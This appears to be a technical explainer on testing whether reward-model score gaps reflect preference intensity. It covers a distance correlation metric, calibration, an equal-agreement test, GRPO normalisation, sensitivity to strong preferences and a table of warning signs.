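Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each reward gap. It would stay the same if every gap doubled, or if the gap for a pair that differs by a dangerous overdose shrank below the gap for a pair that differs by a typo. A developer who wants to read the gaps as intensities or probabilities needs other tests.

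### A correlation for gap sizes

Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC), which ignores the signs of the gaps and compares only their sizes:

PDC = correlation between |true gap| and |predicted gap|

A PDC of 1 means that the predicted gap sizes rise in a straight line with the true ones, and a PDC of 0 means that they are uncorrelated.

| Predicted gaps | Accuracy | PDC |
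|---|---|---|
| 1, −2, 4 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2, 2.1, 1.9 | 1 | −0.65 |

The model in the top row reverses one preference, though all its gap sizes are right. In the bottom row, every preference has the right direction, but the model gives the smallest gap to the largest difference. In a simulation with 1,000 items, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the PDC stayed at its maximum as they reversed the signs of more and more gaps, but fell to about 0 when they shuffled the sizes instead. Developers therefore need to report the PDC together with accuracy.

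Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't affect the PDC, which is convenient because their unit is arbitrary. But neither does adding a constant to every predicted size. Predictions of 11, 12 and 14 also score 1, although they make the largest difference look 27% larger than the smallest instead of four times as large. A margin loss could produce such gaps, since a margin acts as an added distance. A developer who needs ratios should plot the sizes and check that the line passes through zero.

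The definition also draws the two items independently, which for language models would mostly pair responses to different prompts. Training on comparisons within prompts leaves the reward's zero point arbitrary for each prompt, so the calculation should use two responses to the same prompt.

### What can stand in for the true gaps

Nobody can observe the true gaps behind human preferences, so Kaufmann and colleagues suggest fitting a Bradley–Terry model to a whole dataset and treating its gaps as the truth when evaluating models trained on subsets of it. This measures how efficiently a method learns Bradley–Terry gaps. But those gaps are still differences divided by noise, so a model that gave the typo and the recognised overdose the same gap would count as correct.

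Experts' severity ratings and raters' answers to a separate question about size are better substitutes. Amounts of money are another option. Whitfill and Slocum found that the squared error between reward gaps and labellers' amounts on held-out pairs was 56% smaller after training on amounts than after training on directions. Some of that advantage may only reflect units, because a model trained on directions cannot learn the scale of the amounts. The PDC would remove this problem.

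Whitfill and Slocum also object to Bradley–Terry because the amounts cluster more tightly around zero than they would under a logistic distribution. This objection is weak, since Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise in the judgment of each pair but makes no assumption about how gaps vary across pairs.

Held-out grades can also serve as a standard for checking reward gaps, as in the tests by Afsharrad and colleagues, but only if an audit has shown that the grades track preference intensity.

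### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if responses it gives an 80% chance of winning win about 80% of the time. To check this, a developer converts the reward gaps to probabilities with the logistic function and sorts held-out pairs into bands by predicted probability. Suppose one band holds 200 pairs with an average prediction of 80%, and raters choose the favoured response in 140 of them, or 70%, so the error in that band is 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these errors across all bands, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

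Developers can often correct such errors without retraining. *WildReward* (2026) uses Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, so that σ(a × gap + b) matches the observed results. After fitting them on half of a benchmark's pairs, the researchers measured an error below 3% on the other half. This shows that larger gaps went with more reliable predictions, but not that the raw gaps were already log-odds. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes a more flexible correction, which replaces the probabilities in each band with that band's observed win rate.

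What counts as a win also matters. Benchmarks like the one in *WildReward* have an answer key, so calibration against them concerns the chance of being correct. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead trains AI judges to predict agreement among people, by matching the share who prefer each response, as estimated from several raters per pair.

Neither kind of calibration guarantees separate information about intensity. The table compares a perfectly calibrated model with one whose reward gaps equal the true differences, using the same four invented pairs.

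| Pair | Share choosing the better answer | Gap, calibrated model | Gap, intensity model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose | 99% | 4.6 | 10 |
| Typo | 99% | 4.6 | 1 |
| Contradictory doses | 55% | 0.2 | 10 |
| Thank-you notes | 55% | 0.2 | 1 |

Both models always score the better answer higher. The calibrated model has a PDC of exactly 0. The intensity model has a PDC of 1, but its gaps imply that 73% of raters would choose the answer without the typo, and that nearly all would choose the correct answer when the two give contradictory doses. When noise varies this much, no single gap can be both a calibrated log-odds and a measure of how much better one answer is.

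### A test at equal agreement

A developer can test reward gaps much as an auditor tests grades, by holding agreement constant and seeing whether the gaps still follow size.

1. Collect pairs on which about the same share of raters agree, using at least 20 new raters per pair.
2. Ask experts how much worse the worse response is, without showing them the model's scores.
3. Calculate the correlation between the reward gaps and the experts' ratings within that group.
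4. Repeat the calculation for a plain Bradley–Terry model trained on the directions of the same labels.

If the gaps reflect only how often raters choose each response, pairs with equal agreement should have equal gaps, and the correlation between gap and severity should be near zero. The plain model is a necessary control because matching pairs on agreement is never exact. Twenty raters will agree unanimously 12% of the time on a pair where 90% of all raters would prefer one response (log-odds of 2.2), and 98% of the time where 99.9% would (log-odds of 6.9). If serious errors are easier to spot, even a plain model's gaps will rise with severity among the unanimous pairs, so a model trained on grades has to show a clearly higher correlation than the plain one.

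The test should also include a group with lower rater agreement, containing serious and trivial errors that are equally hard to notice. Otherwise a model could pass by assigning large reward gaps to mistakes that are easy to notice.

### How later steps use the gaps

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards matters, so a developer who uses the reward model only for this can skip the tests of gap size.

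Reinforcement learning does use the sizes of the gaps. It usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original language model. Optimal training would multiply that model's odds of giving one response over another by e^(gap/β). Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of the contradictory doses. A gap of 0.2 raises the share of correct doses to only 55% with a β of 1, but to 88% with a β of 0.1. A gap of 10 would make the correct dose almost certain in both cases.

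*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many algorithms use the difference between each response's reward and the batch average. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example, each prompt has two responses, and their rewards differ by 1 for the recipe and by 10 for the medicine.

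| Treatment of rewards | Recipe without the typo | Correct dose |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average | +0.5 | +5 |
| Subtract the average and divide by the spread | +1 | +1 |

Dividing rewards by each prompt's spread removes differences of scale between prompts, though it preserves the relative distances between the rewards when a prompt has three or more responses. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two sets of rewards give the same preferences between language models only if they differ by one multiplier for all prompts, plus any constant for each prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average is therefore harmless, but dividing by its spread can change which language model comes out best.

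The result of the test at equal agreement determines whether dividing out differences of scale loses useful information. Dividing them out is sensible if they come from noise, but if they reflect intensity, the developer should only subtract the average, or give serious prompts more weight.

Dividing by the spread also magnifies trivial gaps, since rewards of 5.00 and 5.02 become −1 and +1 too. Such gaps are common between equally good answers. Viswanathan and colleagues tested a popular reward model on answers to a question asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. It gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles, and gave Jack Sock, who didn't, −18.8. To reduce this problem, they run a reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off, use the variation in its scores to group similar responses, and give each group a single reward. In tests on instruction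 following and mathematics, training on the grouped rewards was never significantly worse than training on the raw ones and was often much better. However, the grouped rewards are modestly less accurate at separating good responses from bad.

Other methods replace the reward with a measure of how a response compares with other responses. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) uses an image's expected win rate against other samples, partly so that several rewards share one range. *InfAlign* (2024) counts a reward model as calibrated if its scores match the ranks of responses to the same prompt. The researchers scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied across prompts. Both papers use "calibrated" in a different sense from the one above, and ranks discard preference intensity completely.

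### Risk and trade-offs between users

Choices under risk depend on the ratios between reward gaps. In the earlier example, a good result was worth 1, a mediocre one 0 and a catastrophe −20, so a 10% chance of catastrophe made the safe action better. Suppose that 88% of raters prefer the good result to the mediocre one and 99% prefer the mediocre result to the catastrophe. With the mediocre result still at 0, the Bradley–Terry rewards are 2.0 for the good result and −4.6 for the catastrophe. The risky action then averages 0.9 × 2.0 − 0.1 × 4.6 = 1.3, so a system using these rewards would choose it over the safe action.

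Trade-offs between users also need a common unit. Suppose seven users each gain 1 from detailed answers and three each lose 3. The total is −2, which favours short answers. But if the three users' numbers are twice as large only because they give more extreme ratings, their losses should be halved, and the total becomes +2.5, which favours detailed answers. Even a perfect PDC for every user wouldn't show which total is right. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the question by treating the preferences as those of a single developer.

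### Strong preferences and small changes

The gaps for near-unanimous preferences are also the hardest to pin down. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how a Bradley–Terry model's prediction for one pair depends on its predictions for others. In their example, a dataset gives A a 99% chance of beating C and C a 2% chance of beating B. Two training runs learn slightly different probabilities for A over C:

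| | A over C | C over B | A over B, implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 99.99% | 2% | 99.5% |
| Run 2 | 98.01% | 2% | 50% |

The paper gives 96% for the top right figure, but its formula yields 99.5%. The reward gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. When a probability is near 0% or 100%, a small change in it means a large change in the gap. The gap between A and C is 9.2 in one run and 3.9 in the other, while C trails B by 3.9 in both.

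Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. One animal was preferred to a second in 99% of examples, the second was preferred to the third at rates from 0 to 100%, and no example compared the first with the third. The trained model's preference on the missing pair swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some swings happened where the theory doesn't predict them, which they tentatively attribute to the language model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

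They conclude that developers must either accept this sensitivity or weaken strong preferences, as soft labels do. They also recommend collecting rankings of three or more responses, because the probability of a whole ranking is less sensitive by their measure. However, the Plackett–Luce model they use for rankings implies the same pairwise probabilities as Bradley–Terry for any scores, so reward gaps would still be sensitive in the same way.

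Anyone who reads intensity from large gaps should therefore train with several random seeds and check that the gaps keep their relative sizes.

### Signs that the gaps are misleading

Some faults come from how developers make the pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses datasets in which the winner is the best of N sampled responses. The learned gap between two responses grows with N, and grows faster when more of the sampled responses fall between them in quality. For example, if the loser is a random sample and there are many possible responses, the gap between a response better than 90% of samples and one better than 45% is (N − 1) × log 2. The same two responses are therefore 0.7 apart when N is 2 and 4.9 apart when N is 8.

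A reward model can also favour responses from particular language models. *CHARM* (2025) compares the win rates between language models implied by a reward model with those implied by their Chatbot Arena ratings, and finds that some language models' responses score too high.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) has a test called Ties for equally good answers. It checks whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones.

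| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Split pairs have gaps as large as agreed pairs | Training on one aggregated label per pair | Keep every rater's label, and look for differences in taste |
| Gaps follow length | Raters favour long answers, or a guideline breaks ties by length | Pad some answers with empty sentences, which should not raise their scores |
| Equally good answers score far apart | The model has learned irrelevant features | Run a Ties test, and group similar scores |
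| A typo and an overdose get the same gap | The gaps measure reliability | Train on answers about size |
| The same typo costs more in recipes than in contracts | Noise or cutpoints differ between topics | Plant identical errors in each topic, and rescale if the harm is equal |
| Gaps on easy pairs keep growing during training | The plain loss sets no upper limit | Stop earlier, or use soft labels |
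| Gaps depend on the source of the pair | Best-of-N selection, or a bias towards one language model | Compare gaps on pairs made in different ways |

A large reward gap can be correct even when raters are split on a pair. If most raters overlook a wrong dose that a pharmacist notices, a model trained partly on experts' labels may correctly give the two answers very different rewards. Before shrinking such gaps, a developer should have an expert review a sample of the pairs.
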